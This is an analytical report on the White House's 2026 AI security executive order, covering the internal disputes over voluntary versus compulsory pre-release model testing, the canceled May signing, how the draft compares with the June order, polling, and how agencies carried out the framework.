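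David Sacks, the former AI czar who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, was the best-known opponent of strict review. He too played down Hassett's remark. Sacks told Fox Business that American labs were not "the real issue." He said Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the country needed to harden its systems. His argument has some force against licensing, since an American office could not stop a Chinese lab from releasing a model, but it is weaker against testing, because early tests of American models could warn defenders what Chinese models would soon be able to do.

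Wiles and Bessent were somewhere in the middle. The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* reports that they wanted companies to voluntarily keep the government informed about their work, which is close to what the May draft proposed. One official called a more worried group "AI hawks who are afraid of it". This account came after the canceled signing, when officials had reasons to blame one another, so the camps may have been less distinct in early May.

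National security officials had their own reasons for wanting early access to models. One US official told Politico that part of the goal was to let intelligence agencies study and exploit new models before Russia and China learned what the models could do. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, appeared to endorse a role for those agencies on May 7. Agencies with this aim need early access but have little use for a veto, which may be why some officials wanted access without a veto.

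It is less clear how many officials wanted truly compulsory review. The senior official who spoke to Politico on May 7 said it was "one or two people", but was trying to calm the industry at the time. Mitchell's sources described a broader split between officials who preferred a light touch and others who wanted to vet new models aggressively. The sources said that worries about AI-enabled attacks before the midterm elections had pushed the White House toward tougher rules.

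Talk of vetting may also have helped the administration in Congress. An AI industry source told Mitchell that Democrats had become more interested in negotiating over the White House's proposed AI legislation since the first reports of vetting. Some Democrats also wanted the White House to act. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey told Axios that Trump could use an executive order to set up a testing process while Congress worked on a law.

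### The Bannon letter

The most prominent public call for compulsory review came from Trump's own supporters. On Friday, May 15, a conservative group called Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 people, including his former chief strategist, Steve Bannon. About three dozen signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Axios reported the letter on Monday, May 18.

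The letter supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before deployment. The approval requirement made this a call for licensing. The letter argued that systems able to help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserve the same care as nuclear technology and aviation. Nuclear and aviation licensing both rest on statutes, and AI licensing almost certainly would have to as well.

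The signers could point to some public support. Mitchell cites a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies in which 82% of voters backed giving officials early access to new models. The institute was not neutral, since The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Michael Toscano of the institute among the signers, but 82% is still a very large majority. The poll does not show that voters wanted licensing, because early access is much milder than government approval.

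The letter Humans First sent on May 15 had no visible effect on the draft. Axios reported that even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval, and on May 19 ONCD briefed companies on a voluntary plan.

### Where the clause against licensing came from

According to a single source quoted by Axios on June 2, Sacks and Ryan Baasch pushed for the language that rules out mandatory licensing. Baasch was deputy director of the National Economic Council and worked directly under Hassett, so the council may have been divided, or Hassett may never have wanted licensing.

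They must have succeeded before May 21, since the clause is in the leaked draft. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that officials had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, but that Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory.

Hassett's remark probably gave the clause's supporters a useful example. When Trump signed the June order, Sacks presented the ban as an answer to fears that it "could morph into an ‘FDA for AI’", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the clause is not evidence that an earlier draft had imposed licensing, because lawyers often add such language to rule out a reading that worries someone.

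The clause also covers less than its supporters suggest. It mentions licensing, preclearance and permits, but not compulsory testing or notice. Testing and notice are optional under the draft because Section 3(b) calls the framework "voluntary". The same Axios source said that Sacks secured the voluntary framework while "some pushed to make it mandatory". The source did not name these people or say whether they wanted approval, testing or only notice.

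### Was there ever a compulsory draft?

Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* states, without attribution, that "originally, the order would have compelled AI companies" to share advanced models before launch. Gizmodo's *Trump’s AI Executive Order* also described "a bit of a reversal", but more carefully, saying only that the order had "initially sounded like" a sweeping change.

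The best evidence for the claim is Mitchell's story of May 20. Her sources said that members of the administration had previously considered "a draft executive order requiring government officials to have early access" to new models. This is stronger evidence than reports of an idea under discussion because it refers to a draft. But the story does not date or quote the draft, and it does not establish that her sources had read it. It is also unclear what a company would have had to do, or what would have happened if it refused. The White House had several drafts in early May, so this one could have been a rival to the May draft rather than an earlier version of it.

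Her account still deserves some weight, because the leaked text confirmed what her sources said about voluntary vetting and the lack of a plan for dangerous models. Her sources were wrong, or out of date, about ONCD's role.

The other reports describe proposals. Bloomberg referred to "earlier thinking", and Wendler and colleagues called a required review "an idea" that the administration had suggested and then distanced itself from. Officials can suggest an idea to companies and reporters without drafting a clause to carry it out.

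Nobody appears to have published a draft that made review compulsory, and no one identified as having read one has described its terms. The older documents that journalists saw also don't support the claim that review was once compulsory. The Washington Post found the signed order close to the earlier draft it had seen, which would be unlikely if that draft had compelled companies to take part. The outline that Nextgov/FCW viewed may have lacked the ban on licensing, but that would not have made the testing compulsory.

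A draft that made review compulsory may still turn up, since the White House worked on several orders that spring. Even if one existed, officials had dropped the requirement from the planned order by May 8, almost two weeks before Sacks called Trump to object to it.

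## Why did Trump not sign it, and do the objections fit the text?

Trump said publicly that he didn't sign the order because it might interfere with America's lead over China in AI. Unnamed officials mostly blame a phone call from David Sacks, his former AI czar, on the morning of the planned signing. Sacks and others mainly objected that the order would delay new models and that its voluntary review would turn into licensing. The May draft would not have required either, but both were reasonable worries about how officials might use it.

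### What happened on May 20 and 21

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to an Oval Office signing the next afternoon, Frazier and Rozenshtein report. It had already postponed the signing several times, according to Gold and Holmes. *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's article and the fullest account of the two days, says that officials were still disagreeing late on Wednesday night about how onerous the order would be for the industry.

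Earlier in the week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had briefed Sacks on the order. He told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter window for sharing models. On Wednesday night he began to raise concerns. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official who said that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it".

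The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Some executives were already flying to Washington. Guests received an emailed apology and a promise of details about a future date.

At an Oval Office event about loosening a refrigerant rule, Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He said that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to endanger that lead. After praising what AI was doing for the economy, he added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." It was unclear which provisions he had in mind, according to WDEF's *Trump says he’s postponing AI executive order*, a CBS News report.

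Trump gave only slightly more detail the next morning. When Politico asked whether technology executives had expressed qualms, he replied, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself," and said he had "many" of them.

### Did Musk and Zuckerberg stop the order?

Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Its sources said the three men did this by appealing to "accelerationists", people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office. Axios reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which would have been early enough to influence him.

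Musk denied it, writing on X, "This is false. I still don't know what was in that executive order." He added that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterward, according to an AFP story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The Washington Post's story partly supports them. It opens by attributing Trump's decision to last-minute calls with industry leaders and Sacks, but further down, one of its sources says the Musk and Zuckerberg calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone. The same source says Trump then told his staff the order could not move forward. If this is right, Sacks helped stop the ceremony, and the two executives may have helped turn a postponement into something closer to a cancellation.

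Musk and Zuckerberg probably did not cause the cancellation, though Axios's sources disagree. Musk and Meta had an obvious interest in denying the story, but they denied it on the record, and an anonymous source in the story agrees with them about the timing. Musk's company xAI had also agreed to voluntary government testing just over two weeks earlier.

### The other explanations

One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source added that Sacks "hated" the order too, and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive name for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributes the "doomers" remark to a government official, but Axios does not identify its source as one. Trump may well have been unenthusiastic, but a general dislike of regulation doesn't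 explain why he agreed to a signing, or why he signed a very similar order 12 days later.

Another explanation is that some chief executives could not come at short notice. Four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that this was part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send more junior executives. Trump had taken technology chief executives to a summit in China the week before, so their absence from his ceremony might have annoyed him. The absences were apparently not a boycott, since Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) says that several of the absent executives still signaled support for the order. The absences could explain the delay, but they don't explain why Trump complained about the text.

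Officials also blamed one another. "It could be CEOs, or egos in general," a government official told Axios. "Everyone hates each other in the political tech space." By then officials had been arguing for weeks about how strict the testing should be and who should do it.

Infighting may explain why the order was so easy to stop. If the White House had settled its disagreements before sending invitations, one call from a former official would probably not have stopped the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein's main complaint is that the administration had no reliable process for resolving disputes about AI.

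Little of this is on the record:

| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| The order could have been a "blocker" and hurt America's lead over China | Trump | Yes |
| Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning and "derailed" the order | A senior White House official | No |
| Musk and Zuckerberg helped to persuade Trump | People familiar with the matter | No, but Musk's and Meta's denials are |
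| Trump "just hates regulation" | One source | No |
| Absent chief executives contributed to the delay | Four people familiar with the planning | No |
| Egos may have been to blame | A government official | No |

Sacks did not respond when Cai and colleagues asked him for comment, so the accounts of what he told Trump come from other people, some of whom had worked on the order and were angry with him. Still, several news organizations reported the call, and the arguments they attribute to him are consistent with what he had been saying in public. The call was probably the immediate reason Trump did not sign the order.

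### Would the order have delayed new models?

Sacks reportedly told Trump that government reviews would slow innovation and help China catch up. Companies objected more narrowly to the length of the pre-release window. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pushed to cut it from 90 days to 14. Several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models 90 days before release.

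Under the draft, they could have offered the 14 days they wanted, or none. Officials who worked on the order made much the same point when Sacks objected.

The companies had a reason to bargain over the 90-day maximum even though it did not bind them. Agencies still had to design the framework, and they might have treated 90 days as the normal period. A company that offered two weeks when officials were hoping for three months could have looked uncooperative, a risk if it sells to the government. Lowering the maximum would have protected companies from this pressure.

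Sacks also warned that the order could slow incremental updates to existing models. Officials replied that minor updates would not be delayed. They were right that no company would have had to wait, but the draft does not exempt updates. A slightly improved version of a model over the threshold would presumably have been over it too, and the draft does not specify whether the government would expect to examine the new version. Companies update their models often, so an exemption for minor changes would have been worth adding.

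The delay would have depended on how long before launch a company finished its model. A developer that finished a model in July and planned to release it in October could have shared it in the meantime with little delay. A developer that finished two weeks before launch would have had to wait another 11 weeks to give the government the full 90 days. When companies are competing to release models quickly, the second case is probably more common. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a company that took part fully could then lose customers to a rival that did not.

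Fourteen days would have been much easier on developers, but it might have been too short for the government, because the aim was to prepare defenses as well as to test the model. Maintainers need about two weeks just to fix a serious flaw, and users then have to install the patch. The government may therefore have had time to find out that a model was dangerous without being able to do much about it. The short period would matter less if trusted partners then got access to the model a reasonable time before its public release, which the draft allowed but did not guarantee.

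#### Could the government have kept up?

Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months, which raised doubts about whether testers could keep up. With a 14-day window, they would still have had six models to test every three months, and only two weeks for each.

Frazier and Rozenshtein's doubts were about CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing unit. The draft relies more on the NSA, so the shortage might have been less severe than they feared. However, CISA, which shared responsibility for the work, was short of staff.

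Under the draft, slow testing could not have held up a launch. If the NSA had not finished by the release date, the government would have learned less than it hoped. Slow testing would have been a serious problem only if companies felt unable to release a model without the NSA's results. Reuters reports a related fear among technology industry advocates, that companies might have to change how their models perform to address security concerns. The draft does not require such changes, though a company would find it awkward to ignore a warning from the NSA.

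#### Would a delay have helped China?

Ninety days is about half of America's lead, going by Sacks's estimate that Chinese models would develop advanced hacking abilities in about six months.

A company can keep working while officials test its model. It can use the model internally and train the next one, so a later release date does not set its research back by the same amount or put it 90 days behind China. The delay mostly means that the company loses sales and customers wait longer for a better model. Those losses matter, particularly to an administration that was counting on AI for economic growth.

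Some officials who supported the review also cited China, according to *Silicon override*. They said that without the review, China could use new American models to attack the United States. An early look would have given defenders time to prepare for such attacks. Whether the order would have helped or hurt the United States against China therefore depends on how well officials would have used that time, which Trump's remarks about America's lead do not address.

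Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who used to work on AI policy for a Democratic-led Senate committee, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea". She also thought slow reviews could come at a "very large cost to innovation". This seems about right, but the harm to innovation under the draft would have depended heavily on how long companies waited.

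### Would voluntary review have become licensing?

*Silicon override* reports that Sacks and the technology leaders warned Trump that an officially voluntary system could, in practice, leave companies needing government approval. Sacks also feared that a future administration would abuse the system, and pointed to Biden's AI rules as a precedent.

Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, is a good answer to part of this objection. White House officials also told Sacks that the order would not bind future administrations. This is true but not very reassuring, since Section 3(c) would not bind a future president either.

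The order would also have left such a president with secret tests, a threshold, and officials experienced in applying both. These would have made it easier to pressure companies through government contracts or export controls, even without a license requirement.

The White House could put other kinds of pressure on AI companies without the order. *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, reports that shortly before Trump canceled the signing, the White House had refused to let Anthropic give Mythos Preview to several dozen more organizations. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. He adds that the government had not applied the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded its trusted-access program for GPT-5.5, which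 was almost as capable. So Anthropic already needed something like permission, under unwritten rules that did not seem to apply to its main competitor.

This is the strongest support for Frazier and Rozenshtein's reply to Sacks. They accept that a voluntary program can become a template for a compulsory one. But in their view, abandoning the order would only have left the informal arrangement in place, which Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called "opaque and essentially lawless". Big companies might also have been slower to adopt the newest models because they were unsure of the risks.

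They also argue that opponents of regulation should prefer a mild process now to a severe one after a disaster. If a company released a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws on a large scale, and criminals used it to shut down hospitals, the public would demand action at once. If the government had already been testing such models for a year, it would have some idea of which rules might help. Without that experience, it would write rules in a panic, and these could easily be harsher than anything in the draft.

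The argument is plausible but hard to test, and it assumes that officials with a process would follow it. The June export controls on Anthropic are only weak evidence against that assumption, because agencies still had about seven weeks to build the voluntary framework, so there was no finished process to follow. VandeHei's December report of delayed releases is stronger evidence, because the process was finished by then. If he is right, Sacks's prediction looks better than it did in May, even though the text of the order had not changed.

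Sacks had also argued on his podcast in May that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He said "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". But he accepted that the security concerns were legitimate and that the country needed defenses.

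That was true of Mythos Preview but not of GPT-5.5, which was already public. The podcast argument is also about approvals, which the draft did not include. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, which was broadly true. But if so, joining a voluntary program would not have meant much more work for them.

### Who wanted Trump to sign?

The industry was divided. Semafor cites one person familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI supported the order, and Cai and colleagues say the company supported the order's "contours". Kahn reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favored the voluntary system. Neither company appears to have publicly endorsed the draft before Trump pulled it.

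OpenAI had publicly supported something stricter, though. CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in classified settings under agreements with the companies. The week before the canceled signing, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company wanted some version of this to become "sort of a required thing at a national level". A company that already submits to tests has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, but Lehane's statement is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies as a group opposed the order.

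Companies may also have been broadly content with the plan while still trying to shorten the window to two weeks. Industry officials had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, according to one of Cai and colleagues' sources, and the draft gave the NSA a central role.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction in the administration that took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign. Vance was more guarded. At a press briefing two days before the planned ceremony, he declined to discuss the details and said the president wanted to be "pro-innovation" while also "protecting people".

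### What did Republican voters think?

Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters had asked for much tougher rules than the draft contained, and some polls suggest that many Republican voters agreed with them. The most detailed is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10, with a margin of error of four points. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, the group's press release, presents the results as support for Trump's own position.

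Pollsters told respondents that Trump was considering a plan to let the government "test advanced AI systems for national security risks before they are publicly released". About 76% supported the plan and 12% opposed it. Asked how to oversee advanced AI, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred to let companies test their own systems voluntarily. Eighty-one percent said the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat.

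The wording helped produce these large majorities. The question about the plan mentioned Trump and national security, which Republicans tend to like, but not that the plan might cause delays or give China an advantage. Another question offered a choice between a safety review like the FDA's, government approval before release, and "neither". Only 9% chose "neither", but the question didn't offer a voluntary government review as an option.

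The Future of Life Institute, a group worried about existential risk from AI, released a similar poll the day after the canceled signing. Kahn reports that 79% of the Republicans surveyed favored government safety testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. He does not give the sample size or the questions.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives a better idea of how much wording matters. The institute described federal oversight to 1,007 likely voters of all parties in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. National-security testing of the most capable models, the version closest to the May draft, had the lowest support, though a clear majority still favored it.

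None of the poll questions described the draft, which would have let companies choose whether the government tested their models. The Morning Consult results suggest that many Republicans would have found it too weak, which is the opposite of the objection that stopped it.

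## How much of the draft survived in the order signed on June 2?

Almost all of the draft survived in the June order, which has the same title, the same five sections and nearly the same wording. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the two texts "nearly identical" on the day Trump signed. The only change that makes much difference to an AI developer is that the government's early access to a model can now last up to 30 days, down from 90.

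### The two texts compared

The table lists the differences in wording between the copy of the May draft that Gizmodo printed and the official text in the Federal Register. It omits differences in capitalization and punctuation.

| Part | May draft | June order | Does the change matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | "executive departments, agencies, and components" | "executive departments and agencies (agencies), and components" | No, it sets up a shorthand |
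| 2(a), 2(b), 2(d), 2(e) | Defending classified and Pentagon systems, the clearinghouse, the search for grant money | Same | No change |
| 2(c) | Better tools for "Federal agencies" and others | Better tools for "agencies" and others | No |
| 2(f) | "U.S. Tech Force" | "United States Tech Force" | No |
| Section 3, opening | Agencies consult the NIST director | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the NIST director | Slightly |
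| Section 3, opening | "other executive departments and agencies" | "other agencies" | No |
| 3(a) | Classified tests, the threshold and the NSA director's determination | Same | No change |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers may engage "the U.S. Government" | Developers may engage "the Federal Government" | No |
| 3(b)(ii) | Access for up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes |
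| 3(b)(iii) | Choosing trusted partners, misnumbered as a second "(ii)" | Same text with the right number | No |
| 3(c) | No authority for mandatory licensing | Same | No change |
| Section 4 | Prosecuting people who use AI to break in | Same | No change |
| Section 5 | "OMB"; "costs of publication" | The budget office's full name; "costs for publication" | No |
| Date | "May XX, 2026" | June 2, 2026 | It starts the deadlines |

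Most of these changes are routine legal cleanup. The June order also keeps the May draft's gaps. It sets no deadline for officials to tell a developer whether its model is covered, no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and no procedure for dealing with a dangerous finding.

The new wording on NIST brings Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick into the consultations. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, counts this as one of two notable differences, along with the shorter window. The change stands out mainly because the two texts otherwise differ so little. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so its director already answers to Lutnick, and the June order treats the NSA and CISA the same way, with each agency's director acting for a cabinet secretary. Lutnick became important ten days later, when he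 sent Anthropic the export-control directive, but his power to do that came from other laws and he would have had it under either text.

The June order shortens the window for early government access. If a developer plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on October 1, government access could begin on September 1 under the June order, compared with July 3 under the May draft.

Thirty days also leaves less time to act on what the testers find. Suppose that a week into the review, on September 8, they use the model to find a serious flaw in a widely used software library. If the maintainers take the average two weeks to write a fix, the patch arrives on September 22, nine days before the partners get the model. With the 90-day window, the patch for a flaw found a week into the review would have arrived by July 24, more than two months before the partner release. Users would also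 have had any time between the partner and public releases to install the patch, but neither text guarantees a gap between the two.

### How the order came back

WIRED credits the revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Two officials said senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had argued much the same to officials, saying their models were only becoming more powerful.

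Companies had complained that 90 days was too long, but some of the biggest apparently wanted only a shorter window and were content with the rest of the order. This complicates the claim that the industry stopped the order on May 21.

Officials worked on the order through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday, June 1. Wiles and Bessent attended, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, joined remotely. In May, Sacks had gone to Trump without the other officials knowing, and his phone call had helped stop the first signing. Trump approved the order that night because he thought enough of the industry would accept 30 days. Aides drafted the final language on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it that day. Technology industry sources told Axios that negotiations were still going on that morning.

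WIRED's account flatters Wiles and her allies, and some of its sources may well have been close to them. But Axios separately reported that White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed the order on Monday, which is consistent with WIRED's account of the meeting and Sacks's part in it.

The signing also let Bessent begin exploring talks with China about a similar framework for advanced AI, according to one of WIRED's sources. Those talks had been on hold while the administration settled its domestic policy.

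Relations between the White House and Anthropic also looked better that day. The company called the order "an important step" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, said it had given another 150 organizations access to Mythos. Weeks earlier, the White House had refused to let it add several dozen. Relations worsened again ten days later with the export controls.

### Did Sacks get what he wanted?

In a post on X, Sacks called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). He said AI labs could now comply with the voluntary framework without delaying new models.

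He is right about some launches. A developer that finishes a model a month before its partner release can now give the government the full window without delaying the release. One that finishes two weeks before would have to delay it by 16 days, compared with 76 under the May draft.

However, the window was optional in both texts, so the change affected only how much time officials could reasonably ask for. It was a real concession, though "game changer" seems too strong.

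Sean Cooksey concludes in BGR's analysis that Sacks delayed the order but lost on substance. Comparing the two texts mostly supports him. The delay lasted 12 days. Sacks's deeper worry was that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and the June order adds nothing to prevent that. The government still builds secret tests and a threshold, and the clause against licensing is word-for-word the same.

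But Cooksey is a little hard on Sacks. Companies had bargained mainly over the length of the window, and 30 days is far closer to the 14 they wanted than to 90. Before the canceled signing, Sacks had told officials that he could accept the order but would like a shorter window, and he got one. If Axios's source is right that he also pushed for the ban on licensing, he had won that before the May draft leaked, which left little more for him to win short of killing the order.

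### What agencies did by the deadlines

The June 2 signing moved the 30-day deadlines to July 2 and the 60-day deadlines to August 1. Some of the tasks produce little public evidence, because the order does not require agencies to publish the results.

| Task | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Defend classified and Pentagon systems | July 2 | None required |
| Release CISA directives and guidance | July 2 | A directive on security updates, June 10 |
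| Form the clearinghouse | July 2 | Launched July 14 |
| Look for grant money | July 2 | None required |
| Expand Tech Force hiring | August 1 | None required |
| Build the classified tests and set the threshold | August 1 | Classified |
| Design the voluntary framework | August 1 | An official called it complete; the White House has not published it |

CISA issued its directive more than three weeks early, only eight days after Trump signed the order, so the agency had probably begun work on it before he signed. The directive told civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws first, which fits the order's demand for faster defense of federal systems. It does not cover CISA's other main task under the order, helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools.

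#### The clearinghouse

The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline, though the Treasury may have formed it on time and announced it later. Much was still unsettled at launch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the members as the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Pentagon, plus open-source groups and infrastructure operators that the administration did not name. It also reports that Anthropic was expected to take part. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them.

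The administration did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day. The June order directs the Treasury to "form" the clearinghouse but does not name an operator. Officials also did not explain how they would protect sensitive data, which is the more worrying omission because Gold Eagle's list of flaws would be a tempting target. Nor did they say how Gold Eagle would fit in with CISA's existing programs.

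In October, Trump announced another body with an overlapping job, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The task force, named after his preferred term for AI, is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA has no visible role in it, which is strange because the June order makes CISA one of three agencies responsible for the model tests and the voluntary framework. The overlap could also confuse the people the government is trying to help. A power company that wants advice about an AI-discovered flaw might now turn to CISA, Gold Eagle or the new task force.

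#### The framework

Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) circulated a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly sent back edits. Mitchell's sources had said in May that ONCD would write the framework. Although ONCD formally had only a consulting role, they may have been roughly right about how the work would be done in practice.

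On Monday, August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", which was Saturday, August 1. An official also confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but gave no details of the contents. The administration briefed companies the next day.

Public information about the framework comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios, the framework excludes open models and provides that nothing in it restricts them after release. Several offices take part in the reviews, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. The order itself does not exempt open models, so the administration decided over the summer to exclude them. The exclusion may not last, as Mitchell reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework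 to open-weight models.

The White House did not plan to release the text of the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but Semafor reports that officials told companies about plans for a public event in August to promote it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework's publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

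Secrecy is a poor fit for a voluntary program. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not join because they did not know enough about the terms. Stan adds that officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. Leaving them out makes some sense while open models are exempt, but those developers would need to see the rules if officials extended them to open models.

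### Which companies joined, and which models did officials review?

The White House does not appear to have published a list of participants. OpenAI made the clearest commitment. In the week of the signing, it said it would comply with the voluntary order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Anthropic was friendly but less specific, saying it looked forward to working with the White House to implement the order. Google helped edit the draft framework.

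All three sent executives to the August briefing, and Nvidia sent staff. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. A company can attend a briefing without handing over a model, so attendance is only weak evidence of who takes part.

The framework is separate from the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September after a roundtable with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and strong internal controls. Signing the agreement did not commit a company to the June order's 30-day review.

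No model appears in public accounts as having gone through a review under the finished framework. Two come close:

- **GPT-5.6.** OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the limited launch on June 26, according to a company statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. But agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, so this was probably an informal arrangement.
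- **Claude Mythos 5.1.** Anthropic reportedly gave American organizations access for testing before the launch on September 1. By then the framework existed, but the testing could equally have taken place under Anthropic's older agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit.

VandeHei's December report of delayed releases names no models, so it is hard to connect to the framework either.

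### Did reviews delay releases?

Government intervention delayed at least one major release. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The company went along with this but did not want such arrangements to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm.

A twelve-day delay is tolerable. It is within the two weeks that companies had suggested for government access, though they presumably meant two weeks before a planned launch rather than a two-week delay. It is also short compared with the roughly six months Sacks thought Chinese developers needed to catch up on hacking.

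The suspension of Fable 5 did more damage, but it came after the launch, so it was not a pre-release review. RANE warned that such moves could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. The point about sales seems stronger, because a foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight and got it back only weeks later has good reason to consider a model that American officials can't switch off.

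Both cases came before the framework's deadline, so they don't test Sacks's prediction about reviews under the order. Only VandeHei's report covers the period since then, and without the models' names, outsiders can't tell how long the delays were or whether a dangerous finding justified them.

### Did participation become compulsory?

The order still contains the clause against licensing, and no federal rule appears to have required licensing by early December. Duball described the September agreement as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Congress could change this. The Center for American Progress cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two bills, as early attempts to deal with dangerous models.

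Critics with different politics think the program became compulsory anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, argued that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. Ten days earlier, the Brennan Center (2026) had suggested more cautiously that the restrictions on Fable 5 might preview how regulation would work. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the Trump team seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules.

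These critics are right that companies came under pressure, but the June events are poor evidence that the order caused it. The administration could have restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without the order, just as it had already blocked wider access to Mythos Preview.

The Center for American Progress plausibly argues that the two cases are connected, because when OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, it must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. Fear of similar treatment may explain why OpenAI accepted a limited launch, which the order does not mention and which was a bigger concession than an early look. But it cannot explain why OpenAI agreed to take part in the first place, because the company had promised to comply with the order about a week before the export controls.

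Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that the White House would improvise without an orderly process, and that fits what happened in June, before agencies had to finish the framework. The framework that followed is at best a partial remedy, because it gives a few large companies some idea of what officials expect, but the rest of the industry can't read it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules than Thierer does, made the same complaint: "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work."
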